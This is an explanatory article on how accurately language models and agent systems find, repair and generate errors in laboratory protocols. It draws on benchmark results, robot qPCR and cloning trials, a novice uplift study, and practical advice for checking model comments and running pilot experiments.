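| Deleted step | 78.4 / 38.9 | 79.6 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 39.1 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 / 25.3 | 48.2 / 26.8 | 49.6 / 30.6 | 64.2 / 35.3 |
| Replaced value or reagent | 79.4 / 61.2 | 72.6 / 52.6 | 78.8 / 54.0 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.4 / 56.2 | 48.4 / 55.3 | 59.2 / 64.0 | 66.8 / 72.4 |

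Both ordinary models named nearly four-fifths of the deletions but scored only about 39 for repairing them, because a repair requires information that the deletion removed. If the staining protocol is missing its permeabilization step, a model can answer "deleted step" just by detecting the gap. To repair the protocol, it has to use general knowledge to choose a detergent, a concentration and a time, and to put the new step after fixation and before the antibody.

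Naming the kind of error may also be easier than it looks, because a model gets credit for a deletion without identifying the missing step, and a random guess among the four kinds is right a quarter of the time. A model that reports a missing step in every protocol would do well on deletions and badly on everything else. MiniMax-M3, the weakest model overall, named 68% of deletions but only 26.6% of vague instructions, which would fit that pattern. The developers don't report which wrong answers the models gave, so this explanation is speculative.

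Contradictions show the reverse pattern, with repair scores slightly higher than naming scores. If a master mix is made for 24 tubes but a later step fills 48, both numbers are in the protocol, and the sample list shows which is right. A model might call the error a replaced value instead of a contradiction and still fix it, and the wrong label matters little to someone at the bench.

Vague instructions are the hardest to repair, and it isn't clear that a model should try. One example in the benchmark replaces "500 µl of PBS" with an appropriate amount of buffer. Nobody can recover the original volume from the altered text, and any amount that covers the cells may work. LabCompiler's rules require it to leave such a gap for a person to fill unless the protocol supports an answer. That is sensible in a laboratory, but the scoring rules presumably count it as an unrepaired error.

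Repair scores include credit for partial repairs, so they aren't the percentage of protocols that would work. Claude Opus 5's score of 38.9 for deletions could mean that it fully repaired 39% of the protocols and failed on the rest, or that it fully repaired 20% and partly repaired another 38%. In either case, most of its corrected protocols still had errors.

The same paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of the multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions correctly, but its average repair score on the new benchmark was 43.4. Although the tests use different protocols and scales, the gap is about as large as the one between the experts' ProtocolQA scores with and without answer options.

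### Rechecking repairs and learning from past errors

LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with an average repair score of 35.9 when used alone. The system adds a repair loop and written guidance on what to check. After each attempted repair, it compares the new version with the original to see whether the fault is gone and whether the repair has damaged anything that was correct. If the new version fails, the model gets both versions and the reasons for the failure, then tries again. After 12 failed rounds, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't pass it on to the robots.

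The developers compared the loop with a single attempt at repair on 400 of the protocols. The loop raised the average score from 40.9 to 47.0. Scores rose by 10.4 points for contradictions and 9.1 for replaced values, but only 3.3 for vague instructions and 1.7 for deletions. The difference makes sense because rereading can reveal that two steps disagree but can't supply an amount missing from the text.

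LabCompiler's stored experience comes from 400 further protocols with inserted errors. It tried to repair each one, compared its attempt with the reference, and wrote a general note for later use. An invented example of such a note is "look for a detergent step whenever an antibody follows formaldehyde." The model itself doesn't change. With the notes, the system named 77.6% of the errors, up from 66.9%, and its repair score rose from 46.9 to 54.0.

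Without the notes, LabCompiler isn't clearly better than the strongest alternatives. Its average repair score is 46.9, almost the same as the 46.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the guidance and the loop, a weaker model matched a stronger one, and adding the notes put it ahead. But the notes came from errors that the test's developers had inserted in the same four ways as the errors in the test, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with how they insert errors.

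### Errors that students made

To test whether the results carry over to natural mistakes, the developers collected 259 errors from protocols written by student teams for iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. Experts found the errors and wrote the corrections. LabCompiler's notes contain nothing from these protocols.

| System | Inserted errors (named / repair) | Student errors (named / repair) |
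|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8 / 35.9 | 43.6 / 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9 / 46.9 | 54.4 / 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with stored experience | 77.6 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 55.5 |

Repair scores are about the same for both sets, which is some evidence that the inserted errors aren't unrealistically easy or hard to fix. The notes also helped on the student errors, so they must contain more than the test makers' habits. They improved naming by 22 points but repair by only 10, so the system may have learned from them partly how the developers sort errors into four kinds.

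The set of student errors is still selective, because the experts kept a protocol only if it had one clear main fault and they could write a reliable correction. That excludes protocols with many things wrong and those whose fault is debatable. Students also don't necessarily make the same mistakes as language models. A tired student might copy down the wrong volume but is unlikely to invent a catalog number, as a language model might.

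The model graders seem reliable enough for comparing average scores. Eight experts regraded 30% of the answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the graders had scored it, and their average scores were within two points of the model graders'. Disagreements on individual answers could cancel out in these averages, so a single grade is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own answers as well as the other models', but even if it favoured its own, its average repair score was only 34.1.

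The benchmark can't show how often these systems would find fault with a sound protocol, because it doesn't include any.

### Flagging faulty steps among sound ones

BioProBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes sound steps as well as faulty ones. In one task, a model sees a single step, with a note of its purpose and of what comes before and after, and decides whether the step is right. Liu and colleagues call this error correction, but the model only has to answer true or false. A language model created the faulty steps, and experts reviewed every question in the test.

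The benchmark's results page, BioPro Project, lists accuracies for ten models from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 56.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 64.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by the published scores, about half the steps are faulty, so guessing would give an accuracy of around 50%. Liu and colleagues presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also with ten models.

Checkers with similar accuracy can differ widely in recall, the share of faulty steps they find, and precision, the share of their flags that are right. GPT-4 Turbo flagged few steps, with a precision of 80% but a recall of only 16%. DeepSeek-R1 found 66% of the faulty steps, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the sound ones.

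Liu and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering. For QwQ-32b, an open model, F1 (a score that combines recall and precision) rose from 59.4 to 71.4, but accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The scores imply that the model mostly flagged more steps, whether faulty or sound. The share of faulty steps it flagged rose from about 54% to 89%, while the share of sound steps it flagged rose from about 28% to about 61%.

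A model can also flag the right step for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues had a model grader compare each stated reason with the actual error. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45% on this measure and QwQ-32b scored 23%. The grader agreed with human experts about 94% of the time on a sample of 200 answers, so grading mistakes can't explain the low scores. Suppose the antibody in a staining step is ten times too dilute, and the model objects that the incubation is too short. A scientist who trusts the objection will lengthen the incubation and leave the dilution uncorrected.

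Giving a model access to a collection of protocols helped considerably when the test questions came from the same collection. ProAgent, which looks up related passages in the 27,000 protocols that Liu and colleagues collected, reached an accuracy of 81.6% on such questions, but it may sometimes have found the original version of the step it was checking. On ProtocolQA, whose questions came from elsewhere, the lookup raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%. A scientist who has a trusted version of a procedure should give it to the model, but can't expect the same benefit when checking a new procedure.

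### A small model trained to check steps

Shao and colleagues' checker, BioPRM, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of work instead of only the finished result. They built it from Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, and trained it on 22,423 short protocols. BioPRM gives each step an error score and a probable error type, and also scores the whole protocol.

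A language model reads from left to right, so it can miss an error in one step that only becomes apparent from a later one. In the ELISA example, a model that judged step 6 before reading step 7 couldn't detect that the enzyme was wrong. BioPRM therefore scores each step from two internal summaries, one from the end of that step and one from the end of the protocol. In an early version, removing the end-of-protocol summary lowered F1 by 3.2 points.

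The last stage of training uses 10,586 pairs of protocols that are identical except for one detail in one step. If *Δ* is the error score of the faulty step minus that of the correct version, training minimises ln(1 + e^(−*Δ*)). This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the faulty step scores 2 higher, and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The model therefore learns to react to the faulty detail rather than to the protocol's general look. This stage raised F1 only from 76.4 to 76.9, and Shao and colleagues trained the model just once, so the gain could be due to chance.

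The test set contains 11,701 steps, 1,342 of them faulty. BioPRM found 943 of the faulty steps, or 70.3%. It also wrongly flagged about 167 of the 10,359 correct steps, or 1.6%.

BioPRM was best at action errors and worst at state errors, where a step relies on something that isn't there. It flagged and correctly labelled only 102 of 208 state errors (49%), counting those it flagged under another label as misses. These errors are difficult because the faulty step often looks normal, and the checker has to track what earlier steps produced. They were also rare in BioPRM's training data, making up about 9% of the errors and only 198 of the 10,586 pairs. An error made by deleting a step can't form a pair, because both versions must have the same number of steps.

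BioPRM's scores probably overstate its ability to find errors. Language models created the errors in both the training and test data and proposed the labels, so BioPRM trained on thousands of examples of the kind of error it was tested on. In one published example, a step that should compare sequencing reads with a draft genome instead compares the draft with itself. A checker could catch this from the repeated words without knowing any biology. Shao and colleagues made sure that no identical question appeared in both sets, but didn't check whether the same source document contributed to both. Two reviewers checked the protocols the team had collected itself, but nobody reviewed the SciRecipe material by hand when the team built the data.

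Labels can also lower a good checker's score. Only marked errors count, and the supposedly sound protocols come from published sources that contain mistakes of their own. If a model objected to the 200 mM nucleotides in the New England Biolabs sheet, its correct objection would be counted as a false alarm. The true false-alarm rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported ones.

The two October papers also differ on what counts as an error. Shao and colleagues told the models that an unspecified quantity isn't an error in itself, whereas LabCompiler's developers treat a vague amount as a fault. Each choice suits its purpose, because a trained person can decide how much buffer to use for a wash, but a robot must be given a number. Someone who asks a model to check a protocol should therefore say whether a person or a robot will carry it out.

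### False alarms in a 20-step protocol

Shao and colleagues also tested general-purpose models by giving them the whole protocol and asking about one step at a time. The models had to answer with a single digit, without explanation, and choose "correct" unless they had a good reason to object. GPT-6-luna had a recall of 56.6% and a false-alarm rate of 8.4%.

Because most steps in most protocols are sound, even a false-alarm rate of 8.4% can produce more false flags than true ones. In a 20-step protocol with one faulty step, GPT-6-luna would raise an average of 1.6 false flags (19 × 0.084) and 0.57 true ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

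| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 0.70 | 0.31 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 50% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 38.7% | 3.4% | 0.39 | 0.65 | 37% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 0.57 | 1.59 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 0.56 | 2.02 | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.5% | 18.2% | 0.59 | 3.45 | 15% |
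| DeepSeek-flash | 42.5% | 14.2% | 0.42 | 2.69 | 14% |

Kimi K2.5 has the highest recall of the general-purpose models, but it would raise three or four false flags alongside the one error it would probably find. Accuracy is no better a guide than recall, because a checker that approved every step in the test would be right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-6-luna.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the protocol's steps are faulty. If five of the 20 steps were faulty, GPT-6-luna would raise about 2.8 true flags and 1.3 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A flag therefore deserves more trust on a chatbot's first draft than on a protocol that a laboratory has used for years.

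The calculation assumes that the rates hold for longer protocols, which nobody has tested. The protocols in Shao and colleagues' test averaged 4.4 steps, with a maximum of seven. A longer protocol gives the model more context, but also more places to lose track of a material. State errors could be harder to find, because the step that should have produced something may be a page away. The results might be better with the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the comparison leaves out, or with a model that could explain its answer rather than give only a single digit.

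Asking about the whole protocol at once produced even more false alarms. When asked whether a protocol contained any error, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 75.5% of the faulty protocols but also half of the sound ones. GPT-6-luna did slightly better, flagging 75.2% of the faulty protocols and 42.8% of the sound ones. If ten out of 100 protocols were faulty, GPT-6-luna would flag seven or eight of the faulty ones and 38 or 39 of the sound ones. BioPRM, which had a false-alarm rate of 9.4% on this task, would flag eight faulty protocols and eight sound ones.

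A checker can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. If each flag takes five minutes to check, a scientist would spend about 11 minutes on GPT-6-luna's comments on the 20-step protocol and have a better than even chance of catching an error that might waste two days. But a scientist who applied the comments without checking them would change one or two sound steps per protocol, and the suggested fix for the faulty step might not work.

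### Working through a model's comments

Suppose a scientist asks a model to check a protocol for copying the yeast gene by PCR and gets the following comments, invented for this example.

| Comment | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The master mix is for 12 tubes, but a later step fills 24 | Comparing the two steps with the sample list | Double the mix |
| The buffer has no magnesium, and no step adds any | The buffer's data sheet | Add magnesium if the sheet confirms it |
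| A step uses diluted yeast DNA, but no step dilutes it | Searching the earlier steps and the materials list | Restore the dilution from a trusted protocol |
| The primers should be at 0.2 µM, not 0.5 µM | The supplier's range, 0.05–1 µM | Leave the step alone |
| Sixty seconds is too short to copy 2,098 bases | The supplier's rule, and a published protocol that worked with 60 seconds | Try both times on one sample |

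The first three comments describe errors that could ruin the experiment. The fourth is a false alarm, and the fifth is reasonable but may be unnecessary. All five would probably be worded with equal confidence, so the reviewer has to sort them by how they can be checked. The order below starts with the comments that are quickest to check and most reliable.

1. Restate each comment as a claim that someone could check, with the step, the fault and what would go wrong at the bench. Put aside any comment without a consequence, such as a suggestion to consider optimising the washes.
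2. Settle whatever the protocol itself can settle, mainly contradictions and arithmetic. These checks take seconds, and contradictions are also among the errors that models repair best.
3. Look up the comments that depend on an outside fact, using the data sheet, the supplier's page or the cited protocol. Check the model's reason as well as the flag, because the step may be wrong in a different way.
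4. Ask whoever wrote or adapted the protocol about values that are merely unusual. An odd value may come from the trial and error that Singhal describes, and so be the most carefully tested one on the page.
5. Take the repair from a trusted source, especially for a missing step or a vague amount. The model's diagnosis of a missing step is much more reliable than its replacement for it.
6. Follow each repair through the later steps. Doubling the master mix, for example, also doubles the enzyme that the laboratory needs to have in the freezer.
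7. Read the steps that drew no comment. In the 20-step example, GPT-6-luna's silence only lowers the chance that a particular step is faulty from 5% to about 2.4%. The best use of this time is to trace what each step needs, because state errors are the ones BioPRM missed most often, and then to look for missing controls.

After making the repairs, the reviewer can ask the model to check the changed steps and anything that depends on them. Resubmitting the whole protocol until the model flags nothing is a poor rule for deciding when to stop. If GPT-6-luna's false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one step in 83% of sound 20-step protocols, and a scientist who acted on every flag would keep changing steps that were already right.

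## Testing a generated protocol by simulation and at the bench

Reviewing a protocol on paper can't show whether it works. The other options are to simulate it or run it. In *PRISM*, a project at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, five language models planned a qPCR for a liquid-handling robot. The developers tested the robot's commands in a simulated laboratory and then ran a protocol on real machines.

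### Planning a qPCR for a robot

The plan needed four wells, two with template DNA and two controls without it. In the easier version of the task, the prompt gave every volume and well position. In the open-ended version, it gave the goal and the robot's limits, and the model had to work out the rest. The developers judged each open-ended plan on eight criteria:

- a practical choice of wells
- enough space between test and control wells
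- correct volumes
- exactly three thermocycling steps (the heating program)
- the required wording for each step
- the right reagents in test and control wells
- suitable pipettes
- volumes that the robot can transfer and the wells can hold

Volumes are harder to plan for a robot than for a person. Suppose a recipe calls for 0.5 µl of each 10 µM primer in a 20 µl reaction, which gives 0.25 µM. The robot's smallest accurate transfer is 5 µl. Multiplying the whole recipe by ten raises the primer volume to 5 µl, but it also makes the reaction 200 µl, twice what a well can hold. Diluting the primers first is better, as it is when pipetting by hand, since 5 µl of a 2 µM stock in a 40 µl reaction also gives 0.25 µM. Some of the models scaled volumes up to impractical levels.

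Each model had a single-agent version, in which it did everything itself, and a multi-agent version, in which several copies of it divided the work. One copy searched for the supplier's protocol, one wrote the plan, and the rest criticised and corrected it. The table shows how many of the eight open-ended criteria each plan met, with its F1 score in brackets.

| Model | Multi-agent | Single-agent |
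|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 (1.0) | 4 (0.67) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 (0.77) | 4 (0.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (0.77) | 3 (0.55) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (0.40) | 4 (0.67) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (0.22) | 4 (0.67) |

F1 makes some of these plans look better than they were. All the scores fit the formula 2*k*/(8 + *k*), where *k* is the number of criteria met, so a plan that met four of the eight scored 0.67.

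In the multi-agent version, every model except GPT-5 got the volumes wrong and failed on thermocycling and wording. Both Gemini models also put the wrong reagents in some wells. In the single-agent version, three models got the volumes wrong, four failed on thermocycling, and all five failed on reagents and pipettes.

Some of these failures wouldn't spoil a qPCR. Wording affects only the software that reads the plan. A plan could also fail the thermocycling criterion by listing the two temperatures of a cycle on separate lines, which doesn't change the reaction. Wrong volumes and reagents are more serious.

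GPT-5 also had an advantage because it wrote the reference protocol. The developers had a biologist validate GPT-5's plan for the easier multi-agent task, then compared all the other plans with it. Other models could therefore lose marks for workable choices that differed from GPT-5's, while GPT-5 would tend to make the same choices again. GPT-5 got a perfect score on the easier multi-agent task because its plan was compared with itself.

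GPT-5 was probably still the best of the five at this task. Its single-agent plan became fully correct after two rounds of revision, while no other model produced a fully correct open-ended plan within three rounds. Some plans got worse with revision because the models added redundant steps or changed correct actions. All five models date from 2025, and each score seems to describe only one plan, so the exact ranking means little.

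### What a simulated laboratory can catch

After planning the experiment, each model had to turn the plan into commands for a robot arm, a plate sealer, a thermocycler and other machines. The correct sequence has 18 commands. Of the six models in this part of the study, only GPT-5 got everything right on its first attempt. The other five left out the commands that open the thermocycler and the plate reader before a plate is loaded.

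The simulated laboratory is a three-dimensional software copy of the real one. It stops the run if the arm hits something it shouldn't, reaches for a plate that isn't there, or tries to put down a plate it isn't holding. It also rejects positions the arm can't reach. The software then describes the problem in English, and the model tries again. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two runs because they fixed both closed machines after an error message that named only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three because they fixed only the machine named in the message.

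Asking the model to check its own work was less effective. The developers turned the simulation off and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. The model fixed that conflict but approved a protocol that still pushed plates into closed machines.

The simulation doesn't model liquids, chemical reactions or living cells, so a plate filled with water instead of the right reagents would pass, as would the PCR without magnesium described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's protocol passed every check, but a researcher noticed that it lacked a step for peeling the seal off the plate, which had to be done for the plate reader to measure correctly. Some simulators include biology, such as the one that tested DNA constructs in BenchBench-Cloning, but they can apply only the rules that someone has written into them.

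Jiang and colleagues ran a different kind of software check on 294 protocols that models had turned into robot code, testing for invalid code, settings that didn't match the instructions, and impossible volumes or plate positions. Their own system, ProtoPilot, passed 96.6% of the time, compared with 17.7% for GPT-5.5 and 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet Claude Opus 4.7's code scored 97.9 out of 100 for following the protocol. It probably failed mainly because it broke the conventions of particular machines, which ProtoPilot had stored instructions for. The result of such a check is little evidence of whether a protocol's biology is sound.

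### Bench results

In *PRISM*, robots ran a generated qPCR protocol after a researcher had reviewed it. The test wells gave a strong signal, the control wells stayed at background, and the readings were similar to those a scientist got by hand. The dye binds to any double-stranded DNA, so the signal doesn't identify the product, but the clean controls mean contaminated reagents are unlikely to explain it. The run shows that one short protocol, based on a commercial kit, worked. The developers also generated a longer protocol for staining cells with several dyes, but tested it only in simulation and by expert review because they lacked some of the equipment.

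O'Donoghue and colleagues, whose line-by-line review of rewritten protocols is described above, ran an earlier bench test in 2023. They had GPT-4 search their collection for related protocols and write two new ones using only operations from those it found. A scientist judged both accurate and detailed enough for a competent colleague to follow. The team then ran one, which grew a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* overnight and froze it in glycerol for storage. They didn't run the other because they didn't have the organism.

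The scientist used the amounts and conditions that GPT-4 had given. An hour after finishing, the team thawed the cells and spread them on a plate, where they grew. A control plate without bacteria stayed clear. O'Donoghue and colleagues concluded that the protocol was correct, but the test was easy to pass. An overnight culture commonly contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so even if freezing had killed 99.9% of them, enough would have survived to cover the plate. Thawing the cells after an hour is also a poor test of long-term storage.

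The protocol was also ambiguous about the concentration of glycerol to add. One line calls for 0.5 ml of glycerol, while the comment beside it specifies 50% glycerol. When mixed with an equal volume of culture, pure glycerol gives a final concentration of 50%, and 50% glycerol gives 25%. Bacteria usually survive freezing at either concentration, so the successful run doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

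ProtoPilot has the most extensive bench results. Jiang and colleagues ran its protocols on a liquid-handling robot, mostly for routine work with DNA and laboratory bacteria. Several tasks involved plasmids (small circles of DNA that bacteria copy) and clones (colonies that each grow from a single bacterium).

| Task | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start 96 bacterial cultures | Cloudy wells | 96 of 96, with clear blanks |
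| Test 24 clones by PCR | A band of the expected length | 24 of 24 |
| Build two plasmids | At least one clone with the right sequence | 2 of 2 |
| Make 16 altered plasmids | The right sequence | 15 of 16 |
| Assemble and clone four pieces of DNA | At least one clone with the right sequence | 4 of 4, after two revisions |

The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. In the last task, 93 of 96 clones gave a PCR band of the right length. Jiang and colleagues then sequenced 48 of those clones, and only 29 (60%) had exactly the right sequence. A wrong base doesn't visibly change the length, so the PCR check can't detect it. A scientist who needs one correct clone can discard the rest, so "at least one" is a reasonable standard for this kind of work, but it would be a poor standard for a diagnostic test, where every result counts.

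People also contributed to these results. For the cloning tasks, ProtoPilot prompted the users for details of the DNA sequences, reagents and equipment, and they confirmed the plan before it wrote any robot code. Jiang and colleagues don't count the users' changes, so the results don't show how often ProtoPilot's first draft would have worked.

The last task failed twice before it succeeded. First, a PCR produced an unwanted band as well as the right one, and ProtoPilot redesigned the primers. Later, the bacteria grew too densely to pick out single colonies. The plates contained an antibiotic that should have killed any bacterium without the plasmid, yet colonies also grew on the negative control. ProtoPilot attributed this to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates, and changed both at once. The next control plate was clear and the samples grew as separate colonies, but the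 result doesn't show which change solved the problem.

### Improving a protocol through repeated experiments

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, measured by the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio and used a harmless test system, inserting a GFP gene into a common plasmid.

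In the first stage of the procedure, enzymes join the pieces of DNA, and in the second, bacteria take up the joined DNA. For the first stage, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants in each round. Scientists carried them out, counted the colonies, and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. After five rounds and 44 reactions, the best variant was 2.6 times as efficient as the original. It added two proteins that help matching strands of DNA pair. For the second stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round, and the best one improved efficiency 36-fold.

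Most of the 79-fold gain therefore came from the second stage, where the scientists kept the best of a batch of suggestions from GPT-5, rather than from learning through feedback.

These results don't show that GPT-5 can write a correct protocol on the first attempt. The project started from a commercial procedure that already worked, and scientists tested 57 variants to find two that made it much better. A model whose suggestions helped only 5% of the time would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one improvement in 57 attempts. A scientist with one set of samples and one generated protocol can try only once. The project also had a quick, clear measure of success, which many experiments lack.

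Picking the best of many results can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI measured each variant only once in the first screen. If all 44 variants were no better than the original and a single measurement typically varied by 30%, the best of them would still look about 65% better by chance. When the team retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI's final figures are more reliable because they come from three independent experiments. The team also tested the two new proteins separately, and each one alone made the procedure worse than the original, so the improvement seems to depend on the combination.

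OpenAI used a larger feedback loop to find cheaper mixtures for making proteins without living cells. An automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and production costs fell by 40%. A search this large can succeed even if most of the suggestions fail.

In the cloning project, a robot and human scientists each compared an early variant of the protocol with the original. They found similar improvements, with the variant 2.13 times as efficient as the original for the robot and 2.39 times for the scientists. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies overall. OpenAI suggests that imprecise pipetting, temperature control and handling of the cells may be to blame. A tenfold loss from handling could easily hide a small error in a protocol or be mistaken for a large one.

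### Protocol errors and hand skill

The same problem affects the largest published trial of beginners using language models in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted a core sequence of three tasks that represented work that could be misused. They received safety training but no laboratory training or protocols.

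Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but there were too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Reliably detecting a doubling would have taken at least 250 people in each group.

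The trial wasn't designed to show how many errors the models' protocols contained. A participant could fail because the protocol was wrong, but also because they misread it, chose the wrong material from the inventory, pipetted poorly, didn't keep a sample sterile, or ran out of time. All of these count as the same failure. A participant could also succeed with a wrong protocol, since a skilled one might have noticed a wrong amount and corrected it.

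Both kinds of problem seem to have occurred. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. People with models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they needed to see how to do things as well as read instructions. The group with models got further on average, with a higher share of people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Partial progress doesn't measure accuracy, since a model may help someone start sooner with a protocol that fails later.

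To separate the two causes, a trial would have to vary the protocol and the person independently. The figures below are invented.

| | Expert-checked protocol | Model-written protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trained technician | 90% succeed | 45% succeed |
| Beginner | 20% succeed | 10% succeed |

In this example, the model's protocol halves the success rate for both kinds of people, but lack of skill lowers it even more. Someone who saw only the 10% in the bottom right corner couldn't tell how much each cause contributed. If beginners had also succeeded 10% of the time with the expert-checked protocol, the protocol errors would have made no difference to them. Hong and colleagues' two groups were both beginners, and neither had a checked protocol. For a routine procedure, it is cheaper to have one trained technician follow several model-written protocols exactly, alongside a trusted version.

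### Running a cheap pilot

A scientist can use the same approach on a small scale before committing valuable samples. Suppose a laboratory has 40 DNA samples, each large enough for only a few reactions, and a model-written qPCR protocol for detecting the GFP gene. The pilot uses none of the 40. It uses spare DNA from cells known to carry the gene, and compares the new protocol with one that the laboratory trusts. With the figures from the earlier qPCR example, the twelve wells should look like this:

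| What goes in the wells | Trusted protocol | New protocol | Expected Cq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known DNA, 1,500 copies | 2 wells | 2 wells | 27.4 |
| The same DNA, diluted tenfold | 2 wells | 2 wells | 30.8 |
| No template | 2 wells | 2 wells | No signal |

The diluted DNA shows whether the protocol can measure how much of the gene is present as well as detect it. With perfect doubling, a tenfold dilution should raise the Cq by log₂10, or about 3.3 cycles. A much smaller difference suggests contamination, or something in the undiluted DNA that slows the reaction. If the two protocols need different heating programs, they have to be run separately, preferably on the same machine and the same day.

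The scientist should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. A reasonable rule would be that the new protocol's Cq values are within one cycle of the trusted protocol's and that all the no-template wells stay blank. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a late signal in a control. The pattern of results then shows what to do next:

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
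| Both protocols pass | The new protocol works on clean DNA | Try a few spare samples |
| Only the new protocol fails | An error in the new protocol, or a slip in carrying it out | Repeat it once, then replace one part at a time with the trusted version |
| Both fail to detect the known DNA | A problem with the DNA, the machine or a shared reagent | Fix that first, because the pilot hasn't tested the new protocol |
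| The no-template wells give a signal | Contamination, or primers copying each other | Replace the water and reagents, and check the product |

Without the trusted protocol, the second and third results would look the same. A laboratory that doesn't have one can buy a control kit with DNA and primers that the supplier has tested.

Replacing one part at a time is slow, but it shows which part was wrong. This matters if the same model wrote the laboratory's other protocols, because they may contain the same mistake.

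The person running the pilot should follow the new protocol literally and write down everything they have to add or change, including small corrections they would normally make without thinking. Ideally, this person didn't help prepare the protocol. They should continue to the final measurement even if the early steps look fine, since the unpeeled seal in *PRISM* would have caused trouble only at the end.

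The pilot should include every stage the model wrote. If the protocol also covers DNA extraction, the scientist should start from spare cells and add an extraction blank. A pilot of a staining protocol needs only three or four coverslips of ordinary cells, including the two controls described earlier.

One successful run is weak evidence that a protocol is reliable. A protocol that fails half the time has a one in two chance of passing a single pilot run and a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. The number of pilot runs needed depends on how serious a failure would be. One may be enough if the laboratory can easily replace the samples, but irreplaceable samples justify several runs on different days with freshly made mixes.

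Real samples may also contain substances that interfere with the enzyme, and a test with clean DNA won't detect them. To check for this, the scientist can add 1,500 copies of the known DNA to a spare sample that lacks the gene. If the Cq is 30 instead of about 27.4, something in the sample is slowing the reaction, and diluting the sample may help. The scientist can then run five of the 40 samples and look at the controls before thawing any more.
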